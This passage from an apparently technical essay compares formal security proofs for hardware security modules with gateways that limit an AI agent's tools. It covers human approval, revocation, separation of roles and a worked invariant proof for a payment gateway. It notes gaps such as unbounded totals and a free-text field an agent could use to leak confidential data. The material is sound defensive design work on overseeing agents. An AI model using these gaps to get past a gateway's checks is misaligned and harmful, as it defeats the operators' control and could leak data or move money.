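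**Services outside the model** also change what a sequence can achieve. An HSM's commands and what callers can compute themselves make up almost the whole system. An agent's tools, however, act on websites, databases and other companies' services, whose owners can add functions at any time. A proof about the gateway therefore depends on assumptions about those services, and may stop holding even if the gateway doesn't change.

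The forbidden result is harder to define when it depends on an action's real-world meaning. Anyone can check whether a caller has learned a 128-bit key, but whether a payment is fraudulent depends on who is owed money and why, which may not appear in the gateway's data. The designer can instead forbid something checkable, such as payments to accounts outside a list, but the proof would then rule out only those payments, and a payment to a listed account could still be fraudulent.

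### Differences that help the designer

Logs and revocation help more against an agent that misuses a gateway than against someone who has extracted a key from an HSM. The agent has to go through the gateway for every payment or deletion, so the operator can notice the first few and revoke its access. This advantage disappears if the power withheld from the agent is access to information.

People can also approve an agent's individual actions. An agent may make only a few important payments a day, and a finance manager can judge whether each one makes sense, which partly makes up for the difficulty of defining fraud in a formal rule. Such approval would be impractical for a bank's module, because it handles far too many requests for anyone to review and a person could not tell much from an encrypted key. Even for an agent, approval has the same weakness as any other check of one action at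 a time unless the person also sees the earlier steps.

### Which conclusions carry over

The lesson about sequences carries over completely, because it depends only on the premises. A designer who adds a tool therefore needs to review it together with all the existing ones. Even a rough, incomplete list of what each tool reads, changes and sends can reveal that one tool's output lets the agent use another dangerously.

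The separation of roles in Focardi and Luccio's configuration also applies to a gateway. In their configuration, an application can call any command but cannot decide which keys are trusted. Similarly, an agent should not be able to change the gateway's policy, its list of approved accounts or the records the gateway uses to make decisions. People who can change these need separate accounts that no agent can use.

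Flaws in 9 of 17 tokens are weak evidence of how many agent gateways have flaws, since the products, interfaces and callers are all different. A proof that a key stays secret also does not establish how an agent may use it.

Complete proofs carry over only to gateways, or parts of gateways, with narrow tools and a precisely defined forbidden result. Suppose an agent has three tools for a company's bank account. It can read the balance, pay up to a fixed amount to an account on an approved list, or ask a person to add an account to the list. The designer wants to prove that the agent can never pay an account that no person has approved.

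Before the first call, the list contains only accounts that a person approved, and the agent has paid nobody. Reading the balance changes neither fact. A payment can go only to an account on the list. A request for a new account adds it to the list only if a person approves it. Since no call can make the statement false, it remains true after any number of calls in any order.

The proof assumes that the gateway enforces its rules and that the agent has no other route to the bank. It does not show that the total amount paid is limited, which would require a rule that counts earlier payments. It also does not rule out payments to a fraudulent account that a person has approved. If each payment also has a free-text note, the proof still holds for where the money goes, but the agent could use the note to send confidential information to a supplier.
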